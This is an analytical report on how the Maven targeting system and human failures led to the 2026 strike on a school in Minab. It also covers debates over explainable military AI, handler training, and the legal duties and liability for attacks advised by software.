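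Maven's vision models, its best-known part, probably mattered little at Minab. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects in images correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. But the school was on a list of fixed sites that the military had compiled over many years, so Maven could recommend it from its database entry without any model having analysed an image of it. Nobody has shown that Claude had a part in recommending the school.

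### How a school stayed on the target list

The entry had once been correct, because the building used to belong to a Revolutionary Guard navy base. Satellite pictures examined by The New York Times show that it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the wall between them to 2015. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school's exact opening date is still unclear.

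In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a June report by Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times. The official database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

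Staff reviewed the building several more times without changing the entry. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". These reviews are harder to understand than the lost note. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the pictures in use were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the building already looked like a school, and a reviewer could have found the mistake by looking at them carefully and asking whether the label still fitted.

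Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, cites a CNN report that senior officers received messages shortly before the war saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The targets went onto the strike list anyway. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds, from the same CNN report, that analysts could not update all the entries before the attack. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the database, sent Central Command the school's entry with a code marking it as a military target, and officers there converted the entry into missile coordinates.

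Maven then recommended the site, among others, for the first day, according to a Bloomberg investigation in September that EconoTimes summarises. Staff finished proposed target lists in minutes, work that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. No specialist in civilian harm examined the site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter that draws on the Bloomberg investigation, reports that Central Command's team of such specialists had shrunk from ten people to one. ProPublica also found that, the year before, Trump officials had sidelined a wider plan to reduce civilian deaths.

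American doctrine also includes an optional procedure, target vetting, to check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. It is not publicly known whether Central Command used it for Minab.

### People, software or both

The main accounts of the strike put the blame in different places.

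| Month in 2026 | Account | Cause of the mistake | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Semafor's sources, in Albergotti | Analysts missed changes in the pictures and public information about the school | Not to blame, and AI would probably have avoided the error |
| March | Officials quoted by The New York Times | Officers used outdated data without verifying it | Unlikely to be the cause |
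| June | Bloomberg, in The Decoder | An analyst's note stayed in an unconnected tool | Better links and more AI might prevent such errors |
| September | Bloomberg, in EconoTimes | Old records, staff cuts and haste | Maven recommended the site, and some staff trusted it too much |
| October | General David Petraeus, in EconoTimes | No cause given | AI helped with targeting, but a person made the decision |

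These accounts are mostly consistent. People made the false entry and failed to correct it, and Maven passed it on in a form that some of them trusted. Petraeus, who is retired and was giving his own assessment, doesn't contradict the September account, because over-reliance can only occur when a person makes the decision.

The main disagreement is over whether AI would have caught the mistake. Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite pictures, or a simple internet search, could have prevented the strike, and that software can process far more of this material than people can. Software could do this, but the military was already using Maven, and the school was still among its recommendations. Software finds a school in public listings only if someone has set it up to search them and compare the result with the target database.

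According to Erfan, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both reports are accurate, each side left the check to the other. The staff misunderstood what the system did, and an explanation of one recommendation would not necessarily have corrected them. A plain statement that Maven did not check the age of its records might have, just as a note on the limits of the damage model might have helped the planners of the Hawijah strike.

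Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI is overstated, because the Pentagon has published no findings and people involved in its review gave Bloomberg several causes. The same kind of mistake happened long before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used old maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. According to the New York Times, military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. They trusted other people much as some of Maven's users seem to have trusted the software.

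Software can still make this problem worse by increasing the number of targets. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran. An error rate of one mistaken strike per 100 targets would produce ten at that scale, even if people checked each target as carefully as before. Several accounts suggest that they checked less carefully.

### What the Pentagon has not published

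The investigation remains secret. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, the findings reached Central Command in April. An official said the later delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system. Lawmakers complained that Central Command had simply held on to the report, according to Egypt Independent. EconoTimes writes that Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date by 26 October, and that Bloomberg had by then reported a plan to wait until after the midterm elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a date.

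The claim that staff relied too much on Maven comes from unnamed people involved in an unpublished review. It is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how many staff these people meant, or whether those staff ignored evidence against the target or never saw any. Automation bias would explain why someone preferred Maven's recommendation to a warning on the same screen, but not why they missed the 2019 note, which apparently wasn't displayed there.

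Officially, the families know even less. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. In later testimony, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, conceded only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Yet one of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, because "it was obviously old info". The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, which depends on both what the people responsible knew and how old the data was.

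### What an explanation would have shown

No published account specifies what Maven displayed beside the school's entry, or whether the display included any reasons. But the press accounts include enough detail to work out what each kind of explanation could have contributed.

| On the officer's screen | What it would probably have contained | Whether it would have exposed the mistake |
|---|---|---|
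| Confidence score | A high number, since the database entry was unambiguous | No |
| Feature attribution | Most of the weight on two fields, the type of building and its owner | Only if she then asked how old those fields were |
| Contrastive explanation | Why this building ranked above another naval building | Only if someone had asked "Why not a school?" |
| Similar past cases | Other naval buildings with the same code | Perhaps, if she compared recent pictures of them |
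| Written rationale | The building's military role and its priority in the plan | No |
| Provenance | When someone last observed the building, and who did | Probably, if she had to act on an old date |
| Warning of conflicting records | The analyst's note from 2019 | Very probably |

An invented rationale shows how little faithfulness would have helped:

> This building belongs to the Revolutionary Guard's navy. The campaign plan gives naval facilities the highest priority on the first day. The building is within range of available cruise missiles.

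Suppose Maven used exactly these three facts and no others. The rationale would then be perfectly faithful, which people usually cannot establish for a language model's reasons. Its first sentence would still be false, and that sentence would look like independent evidence that the building was military, although it only repeated the entry.

The attribution would help slightly more, because it would show that the recommendation depended almost entirely on two fields in one database. A careful officer might then look for a second source, but only if she knew that such fields can be ten years out of date, which the attribution would not show.

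Provenance answers a different question from an explanation, because it concerns the inputs themselves rather than how the system got from them to its output. For Minab it might have looked like this, with some details invented:

> The building type was entered before 2016, and the latest picture is from 2019. The last review was in 2025, with no new picture. An analyst's note from 2019 describes a school at this location.

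Staff had revalidated the target repeatedly, so a display that gave only the date of the latest review would have been falsely reassuring. Provenance information has to show separately when someone last observed the building and when someone last approved the entry.

### How much a date or a warning is worth

A simple model gives a rough idea of what the officer could have learned from each item. Let r be the share of sites that stop being military each year. If nobody updates the database, the chance that a military entry is still correct after t years is

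(1 − r)ᵗ

If r is 1 per cent, 99 per cent of the entries are still correct after one year, and about 90 per cent after ten. That is a good reason to recheck old entries, though most rechecks would find no error.

A conflicting note is much stronger evidence. If analysts write such notes for half of the sites that have changed, and mistakenly for 1 per cent of those that haven't, a note is 50 times as likely for a changed site as for an unchanged one. It then raises the probability that a ten-year-old entry is wrong from about 10 per cent to 84 per cent (from odds of about 0.106 to 5.3).

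It is dangerous to expect a warning that the software can't give. With the same numbers as before, the chance that the entry is wrong falls from 10 per cent to about 5 if the software searches every database and finds no note. If the software has no access to the database that contains the notes, the chance is still 10 per cent. The officer sees the same blank space in both cases, so a useful display would list the databases the software had searched and those it could not reach.

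Checking old entries need not have taken long. If 300 of the 1,000 first-day targets depended on old observations, and an analyst needed half an hour to compare each with a recent picture, the work would have taken 150 hours, or less than four hours for 40 analysts. The New York Times reports that the two main intelligence agencies involved have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional and specialist commands. Those analysts had other work, though, and the job would have been more than three times as large if nearly all the entries were old. The Decoder notes that some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. A warning based on age alone might therefore have appeared beside so many targets that staff learned to ignore it, whereas a note about a school would have stood out.

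There is strong reason to doubt that better provenance would have saved the school. If CNN's sources are right, senior officers went ahead despite messages telling them the list was years old and needed new vetting. A warning beside a particular building is harder to set aside than one about a whole list, especially if the warning contains the word "school". But a date on a screen only helps if someone has the duty and the time to act on it. A rule that blocked any strike on a fixed target until an analyst had examined a recent picture would not have depended on how an officer reacted to a warning.

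### The repairs

Central Command has since made changes of roughly this kind. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report, says that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. The command also added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

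These changes mostly improve the evidence rather than explain the model, which is appropriate given what went wrong at Minab. But Maven still can't correct the official database, so an analyst may learn from Maven that a building is a school while the database still lists it as a naval facility. Anyone who uses that entry through another program could repeat the mistake. The Pentagon has good reason not to let software rewrite its intelligence records unsupervised, but this means a person has to make each correction, and nobody corrected the Minab school's entry after 2019.

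The new checks could also encourage the same misplaced confidence as before. Suppose human reviewers catch 60 of every 100 wrong entries and miss 40. If the software independently catches 80 of every 100, only 8 get past both. If the reviewers leave the job to the software, 20 get through, which is still fewer than 40. But if the software catches only 50, then 50 will get through if reviewers stop looking, more than before it was installed. Nobody has published what share of wrong entries Maven's checks catch, and staff would need that figure to know how carefully to look themselves.

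Retired general Jack Shanahan, the first head of Project Maven, has criticised both the people and the reliance on machines. He told Albergotti in March that there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". In The Decoder's account of the June report, he said that nothing excuses a command that fails to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people for targeting jobs. This shortage limits the value of a warning about an old record, because few people may know how to investigate it.

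Congress discussed the speed of AI targeting at a hearing in Washington on 16 September. Witnesses doubted whether human approval was enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports their doubt, although the officers there may have lacked the right information more than time. An officer who had the false entry and nothing to contradict it could have considered the strike for an hour and still approved it.

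### Maven before Minab

One mistaken strike can't show whether Maven generally makes targeting safer or more dangerous. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied this question in American operations in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's vision models in December 2017. He concludes that civilian harm rose afterward and that there is no evidence that the models reduced it. Airwars published the study in November 2026 with The Intercept, whose version is titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

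The lack of evidence for a benefit is the safer of the two conclusions. It is a fair challenge to officials and companies who say that AI makes strikes more accurate, since they hold the data that could prove it. The rise in harm is harder to interpret because the number of strikes that Maven assisted is still classified. Shabibi could therefore compare periods before and after Maven was introduced, but not strikes with and without it.

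Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 strikes killed 10 civilians in the years before the software arrived, and 60 strikes killed 24 in the years after. Deaths more than doubled, yet deaths per strike fell from 0.5 to 0.4. The software may have made each strike safer. It may also have made the extra 40 strikes possible, and so contributed to more deaths overall. Or commanders may have decided to strike more often anyway, under looser rules or against different targets, and the software may have had little to do with either change. Better reporting of deaths could also have raised the later count. Telling these possibilities apart would require records of which strikes used Maven and what it contributed to each.

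Shabibi also cites Katrina Manson's book on Maven for a single case in which the system's contribution is known. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

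If Barakat's account is true, the software detected the vehicle correctly. A heat map over the vehicle would have been accurate and would have confirmed the commander's belief that something was approaching the raid, but it couldn't have shown him who was inside.

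## The demand for explainable military AI and Wood's objection

Armed forces and humanitarian organisations had adopted principles on understanding military AI years before the strike on Minab. Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, accepts that explanations can be useful but thinks they will do little to help the people who operate these systems in combat. He would rely mainly on training. Much of the evidence on users supports him, though his argument applies better to weapons than to systems that give advice.

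### What the official texts ask for

| Text | Its term | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, ethical principles, 2020 | Traceable | "Relevant personnel" have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation, and others can audit the methods and data sources |
| NATO, principles of responsible use, 2021 | Explainability and traceability | AI applications are "appropriately understandable and transparent", partly through reviews |
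| UK Ministry of Defence, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, 2022 | Understanding | "Relevant individuals" appropriately understand systems "and their outputs", and designers build in ways to achieve this |
| ICRC, position on autonomous weapons, 2021 | Understood, predicted and explained | States ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain |

None of these texts requires a system to explain each recommendation to its user. The British text comes closest, because it mentions outputs. A developer could probably satisfy the American principle with good documentation, an audit trail and a training course. The ICRC's demand is the strictest, but it is a proposal for new law and covers weapons rather than advice.

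The word "appropriate" is vague. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, summarise the UN institute's research, including Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked*. They report that predictability and understandability are neither fixed nor universally measurable, because both depend on the user and the surroundings. A gunner might predict a system's behaviour well in open desert but badly in a city. This variation is a good reason not to set a single threshold, but without one a ministry can call almost any level of understanding appropriate.

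NATO kept its principles when it revised its AI strategy in 2024, and the British Ministry of Defence issued a directive that year, JSP 936, on applying its own principles. The American position is less settled. In January 2026 a strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, ordered officials to align all existing AI policy guidance with it. The memo's passage on "Responsible AI" rejects ideological "tuning" and company limits on lawful military use, but does not mention traceability.

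Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy counts "responsible AI" among the "blockers" to eliminate. The memo's list of blockers doesn't include responsible AI, but it does include testing, evaluation and certification. Their inclusion should worry Wood more than the loss of a principle on explanations, because his alternative depends on thorough testing.

Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, is also under revision. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and, according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) discussed it in *The Pentagon’s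 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The 2023 text applies until the Pentagon issues a replacement.

Some legislators have tried to preserve the older standards. A bill before the U.S. Congress defines the 2020 principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so later changes at the Pentagon would not alter the bill's meaning. It is uncertain whether the Senate's draft rules on autonomous weapons and military AI will win final passage, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

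Developers don't always follow the principles, even while they stand. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the projects said their requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, which a 2021 memo set out as guidance. Officials on three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. The division that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten posts.

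### Wood's case against relying on explanations

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, starts with weapons that contain no opaque AI. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, and the guns that defend ships against missiles assess threats mainly by speed and heading. Soldiers have used such weapons for decades. Wood argues that someone who knows when such a weapon will work and when it won't doesn't need to know why it selected a target.

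Wood is right about these weapons, but little can be inferred from them about current decision support, which uses learned systems such as Maven's vision models and the language models that summarise its data. He adds that opacity can be harmless where it exists. His example is AI pilots that learned to win simulated dogfights, where he thinks targeting mistakes are unlikely. Such mistakes are more likely when an analyst is looking for launchers among lorries, or militants among phone users.

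Wood next claims that explanations mainly help engineers. When a weapon operates unsupervised, nobody can read its explanations during the mission. A list made beforehand of everything that might affect its choices would either be too long to use or leave out something the weapon later encountered. Engineers could still use explanations to train the weapon and to fix it after a mistake.

The radar studies fit this claim well, since developers learned from the clutter share that they should retrain their networks, but it gave an operator almost nothing. But AI advice always has a human reader, because a person makes the decision. Investigators, as well as engineers, also need to look back at mistakes. Spazian and colleagues note that a review after an attack must establish why the system behaved as it did and whether its users reasonably anticipated the effects. Article 36, a group that campaigns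 on weapons, proposes a legal requirement for "explicability" in autonomous weapons in *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, partly to make such judgements easier. Wood says little about the investigators who have to make them.

Wood argues that both short and full explanations cause problems when a person supervises the system. A short explanation leaves out subtle factors behind the decision, and users who have seen the system do well may mistake the explanation for a justification. He cites Rudin's husky and flute example to show how misleading an explanation can be. A full explanation would take too long to read in combat and might require soldiers to train as computer scientists.

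The triage volunteers who ignored the text on their screens and the Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on a name both support the second half of Wood's dilemma. That half is less persuasive for air strikes that staff plan over three days. Wood also assumes that a useful explanation must cover most of what affected the output, but an operator may need only the one fact that should stop her from acting on it. In the experiment with uncrewed vehicles, the software agent's explanations helped by showing what the agent had overlooked, without describing every calculation.

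Wood's last objection is about training. If systems provide explanations, commanders may assume that someone trained on one system can operate another, or that someone who reads the explanations carefully doesn't need to know the system well. Explainability could then become a "check box" that permits deployment.

Wood offers no evidence that any armed force has reasoned this way. The closest evidence is that explanations led individuals, such as the Fort Sill students and the drone auditors, to rely too much on a machine. That doesn't show that commanders would cut training. In the United States, the pressure to shorten testing has come from a desire for speed, with no promise of better explanations in return. Any safeguard can also become a formality. A ministry could name a "trained handler" on a form as easily as it could add a panel of Shapley values to a screen.

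### What a handler knows

Wood would assign a dedicated handler to each opaque system, or small group of linked systems, instead of giving users explanations. Ideally, the handler would train with the system. Wood models this on combat assault dogs and their handlers. Nobody can find out exactly why a dog acts as it does, but its handler knows when it will behave and when it may not, and can fairly take responsibility for it. The handler might also predict that dog's behavior better than an animal psychologist who knows more about why dogs behave as they do.

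Wood illustrates the point with his dog, Buddy, who has at least six kinds of sniffing. Buddy sniffs one way when he is curious and another, faster way when he knows there is food nearby. Wood can tell the difference, but he doubts that a stranger could learn to do so from written instructions.

The example shows the value of familiarity, but it doesn't show that people can predict behavior without explaining it. Wood mostly distinguishes his six kinds of sniffing by Buddy's reason for sniffing, and he writes that his responsibilities depend on that reason. When he puts Buddy on the leash because he has worked out that the dog has found food, he is relying on an explanation, even though Buddy didn't supply it. Wood may mean that a theory someone builds through long practice is more useful than one shown on a screen during a fight. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving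 some operators extra practice and others explanations, then comparing how often each group catches the system's mistakes.

Practice makes people better at predicting errors only if they learn the results. A handler soon finds out whether a search dog has missed something in a training exercise, but an analyst in war may never find out whether her software was right. Years of working with the same software could then make her more confident that she can tell when it is wrong without making her any better at it.

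Wood also uses the example of the *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner. He quotes an account that blames a poor interface and the crew's overconfidence in the Aegis system. Kahn and colleagues say instead that the crew rejected a correct identification. Both accounts support Wood's point that the people and the machine worked badly together. But a warship's crew is already a dedicated team that trains on its own equipment. If Wood replies that this crew was not a good enough team, he needs a way to tell in advance which crews are good enough.

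### New conditions, enemies and updates

Wood quotes a passage from the UNIDIR report in which Holland Michel imagines a drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone may be technically predictable, in that it responds to the same surroundings in the same way, but its operators still can't foresee exactly what it will do because they don't know what is in the tunnels. Wood answers that the same is true of soldiers sent into tunnels. He argues that what matters is whether people can predict how the system will respond to given conditions.

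That is a good reply for conditions that resemble the training. But when UNIDIR announced a later report, it quoted Holland Michel as saying that the failure modes of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". If so, a handler's knowledge will always have gaps, because she can learn from practice only the failures she has seen. Some failures can be foreseen, however, such as the drop in accuracy that Shaya found at unfamiliar radar angles.

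An enemy can also make a model's predictions less reliable. In a hypothetical case, a handler knows from months of trials that when a vision model labels 100 vehicles on open ground as launchers, about 95 of the labels are right. The enemy then adds 60 decoys, each a lorry carrying a long pipe, and the model labels them all as launchers too. Now only about 95 of the 160 labels are right, or 59 per cent. The model still responds to long cylinders as it did in the trials, but a handler who relied on her experience would trust it far too much.

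An explanation might have helped her before the decoys appeared. If developers had found by experiment that the model labels almost any long cylinder on a truck as a launcher, an instructor could have told her so in one sentence. She could then have guessed how an enemy would exploit it. An article in Lawfare argues more generally that explanations could give users and reviewers a firmer idea of how a system will perform. In this case, the developers would produce the explanation well before combat, and their findings would become part of the training that Wood wants.

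Model updates are harder to reconcile with the comparison to dogs, because a dog's temperament doesn't change every few months. Wood sets aside systems that keep learning during a mission because they raise deeper problems of predictability, but replacing a model between missions can affect its handler in much the same way. The January memo calls for the latest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. If a new model arrived every 60 days and a handler needed 40 days to get to know it, she would spend two-thirds of her time with a model she didn't know well.

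Commanders could let a unit keep one version for longer, but the unit would keep that version's faults too. Testers could also run the old and new models on the same 500 past cases. If 470 answers matched, the handler could concentrate on the 30 that had changed. This would miss changes in situations that the 500 cases didn't cover, but nobody can compare two dogs this way when one replaces the other. Handlers of identical software can also pool their experience, so a unit that discovers a fault can warn the others, though until then every unit has the fault without knowing it.

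### Predicting advice and judging it

Most of Wood's examples are weapons. A weapon's behaviour does the harm, so a user who can predict what it will hit knows most of what she needs. Advice does harm only when someone acts on it, so the person deciding needs to know whether it is right. An officer who knew Maven thoroughly might have correctly predicted that it would recommend a building listed as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, without knowing that the building was a school.

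Close familiarity might have helped in another way, because a handler of the kind Wood describes should have known that Maven didn't flag old intelligence. That is a good argument for the training Wood proposes, but this knowledge is about the limits of the whole system and its data. Someone could have it without being able to predict any of Maven's recommendations.

Wood also assumes that developers and armies act in good faith and choose cautious settings, accepting more missed targets to hit fewer wrong ones. Lavender's users were reportedly pressured to produce more targets, which is a reason to doubt this assumption for systems that give advice. If superiors set the score threshold too low, even a well-trained handler can't correct for it unless they let her reject names.

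### Human reasons are also reconstructed

In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019), a lawyer who advises the American Red Cross on the law of war, disputes that soldiers can explain their own decisions, as people who demand explanations from machines often assume. In one experiment she describes, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as those who hadn't to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They explained the choice by their mothers' shopping or the look of the box, and never mentioned the words. In another, people chose the more attractive of two women from photographs, and the experimenter sometimes handed back the wrong picture. People noticed only a quarter of these switches, and those who missed them readily explained a choice they hadn't made.

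Kovite applies this to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was false. He said that five missiles were too few for a real attack, that the warning system was new, and that ground radars had detected nothing. He also mentioned a funny feeling in his gut, which Kovite thinks probably influenced him more. She may be right, but she can't know that. People can give a sound justification for a choice even if they are wrong about what caused it. Petrov's stated reasons were good grounds for doubting the alarm whatever caused his decision, and other officers could have checked them.

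Kovite's conclusion differs from Wood's, because she thinks explainable AI could be easier to correct than people. In 2015 American forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed about 40 civilians. When the aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians, forces on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound and so the people were hostile. Kovite thinks a machine would be unlikely to use circular reasoning like this or to skip a reassessment when someone asked for one.

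Later evidence has weakened that hope. Language models' explanations often leave out a hint that changed the answer, much as the students left out "ocean-moon". A machine can also repeat a false premise, as Maven did with the entry for the school. But testers can rerun a case through software with one report removed and see whether the answer changes. They can't do this with an officer, who will remember the first run, and Kovite could have made more of this advantage.

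Her evidence also creates a difficulty for Wood. He accepts that people are opaque and says that handlers often can't explain how they know an animal or machine is about to misbehave. Their confidence may be as unreliable as the students' explanations, so a commander would need a record of each handler's predictions and what happened afterwards, including false alarms.

### Plans that nobody understands

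Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, make a different case against requiring explanations. Hill teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair is an army officer. They argue that the more inventive a machine's strategy is, the less a commander will understand it. Their best-known example is AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake but which proved pivotal. They warn that an army that rejects such advice may lose to one that follows it, and that any explanation simple enough for the commander to understand might be comforting but inaccurate.

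The examples prove less than Hill and Blair need. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn which strange moves work. It cannot practise war this way. People also remember the strange moves that succeeded more readily than those that failed. Suppose 10 machine plans baffle a general's staff, and 2 are brilliant and 8 are faulty. Following all 10 would bring four failures for each success.

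Hill and Blair also compare such advice to Ulysses Grant's 1863 plan to abandon his supply lines and take Vicksburg, which his subordinate Sherman thought reckless. But Sherman understood the plan and objected to its risk, which is a different problem from an order whose purpose nobody can follow. He also had long experience of Grant.

Hill and Blair propose having several independently developed AI systems examine the same problem, instead of relying on explanations. Advice the systems agree on would go to the commander, and a person would investigate any disagreement. Hill and Blair take the idea from artillery, where crews fire only after independent calculations match. Disagreement would be a useful warning, and a commander could understand it immediately, unlike a long explanation.

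Agreement between AI systems is weaker evidence that they are right if they share their data. If three systems each err in 10 per cent of cases, and their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 1 case in 1,000. If false records in shared data make all three wrong in 5 per cent of cases, they are wrong together in at least 50 cases in 1,000. Three systems using the same database could all have recommended the school in Minab as a target.

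The check also works against the plans that Hill and Blair most want to keep. Several different systems will often agree on a routine plan, but only one may propose a strategy as unusual as Move 37. A human investigator would then have to ask why the machine proposed it.

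## Legal responsibility for a strike advised by an opaque system

The law of war has no rule about explanations. An officer who approves a strike on the advice of software has the same duties as one who acts on a scout's report. An explanation matters legally only if it helps her meet those duties or helps others judge afterwards whether she did.

### Duties before an attack

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I, which states added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. Several of its articles bear on AI advice:

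- Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time.
- Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools.
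- Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026), a legal working paper, divides the duty to verify into four parts. Attackers must gather information, assess its reliability, determine the target's legal status, and confirm that the weapon will strike the same person or object that the information describes. Sari also points out in *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that knowing launchers are lawful targets doesn't show that the object on the sensor is a launcher. For the truck by the warehouse, software did much of the gathering. An explanation could help the analyst mainly with assessing reliability, by exposing a weak basis for the label, but a known error rate or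 a second source could also help with that.

The Protocol sets no percentage for doubt. Britain declared when ratifying it that Article 50 applies only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. Whether or not the doubt must be substantial, a score of 0.87 can't settle whether Article 50 applies, because the score may not be a true probability and the other evidence counts too.

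More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including every NATO member except the United States and Turkey. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed, so the treaty didn't bind the attackers in Gaza or at Minab. Customary law, which arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, still binds them. In its 2005 study of customary law, the ICRC lists the duty to verify as a rule. It does not list the presumption of civilian status, on which states differ, and concludes only that attackers in doubt must carefully assess whether they have sufficient grounds to attack.

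The Pentagon long denied that customary international law includes a presumption that people and objects are protected from attack. In 2023 it revised its Law of War Manual to instruct commanders to presume this protection unless the available information indicates otherwise. A customary duty to review weapons is less certain, though the United States reviews them as a matter of policy.

### Whether advice needs a weapon review

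Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only advises. Some argue that it doesn't, because a program like Maven does not fire weapons, and if helping to choose a target were enough, armed forces would also have to review maps, binoculars and weather forecasts. Others argue that a "method" is a way of fighting, and that an army adopts a new one when it lets software nominate thousands of targets.

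The argument for review is stronger for programs that nominate or rank targets, because a flaw in one can affect every attack that relies on it. An officer handling one target would have difficulty finding such a flaw. Reviewers could also examine what analysts see on the screen and whether they can check it in the time they have.

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), also by Sari, describes another way advisory software might come under review. In September 2026, government experts at talks in Geneva defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Earlier drafts had required functional integration, which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, a program that usually advises people might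 count as part of an autonomous weapon because it can also send data to one. The chair said the new wording meant the same as the old, but Sari doubts this and isn't sure that states intended the result.

### When a mistake is a crime

A breach of Article 57 is not automatically a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must prove that the accused intentionally directed an attack against civilians. A person who believed that a lorry was a launcher lacks that intent, even if the belief was careless. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower standard in its 2003 judgment against General Stanislav Galić, holding that recklessness is enough but negligence is not. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so a prosecutor would need to show what the officer knew about the software's faults.

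A German case shows how hard legal responsibility is to prove even when the adviser is human. In September 2009, Colonel Georg Klein ordered American aircraft to bomb two stolen fuel lorries near Kunduz in Afghanistan. An informant had repeatedly assured Klein's staff that only insurgents were there, but the bombs killed dozens of civilians. Federal prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because Klein had not known that civilians were present. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected compensation claims by victims' relatives.

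Command responsibility covers superiors who fail to stop breaches by their subordinates. A commander who approves a strike himself is responsible for his own decision. Under Article 86, a superior is at fault if he knew of a breach, or had information that should have led him to conclude that one was happening or about to happen, and did not do what he could to prevent it. Software is not a subordinate in this sense. Criminal liability on this basis also generally requires a crime by the subordinate, so an analyst's honest mistake would not make the superior liable. The rule matters more for a general who learns that his officers are knowingly risking strikes on doubtful targets and lets them continue.

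A state is responsible for breaches of law by its armed forces, whether or not any individual is guilty. If everyone took all feasible precautions, an honest mistake is not a breach and the state owes nothing by law, though it may choose to pay. In 1996 the United States, without accepting legal liability, agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of those killed when the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner. An American appeals court had already dismissed a suit by some of the families against the government and companies that helped build the Aegis system.

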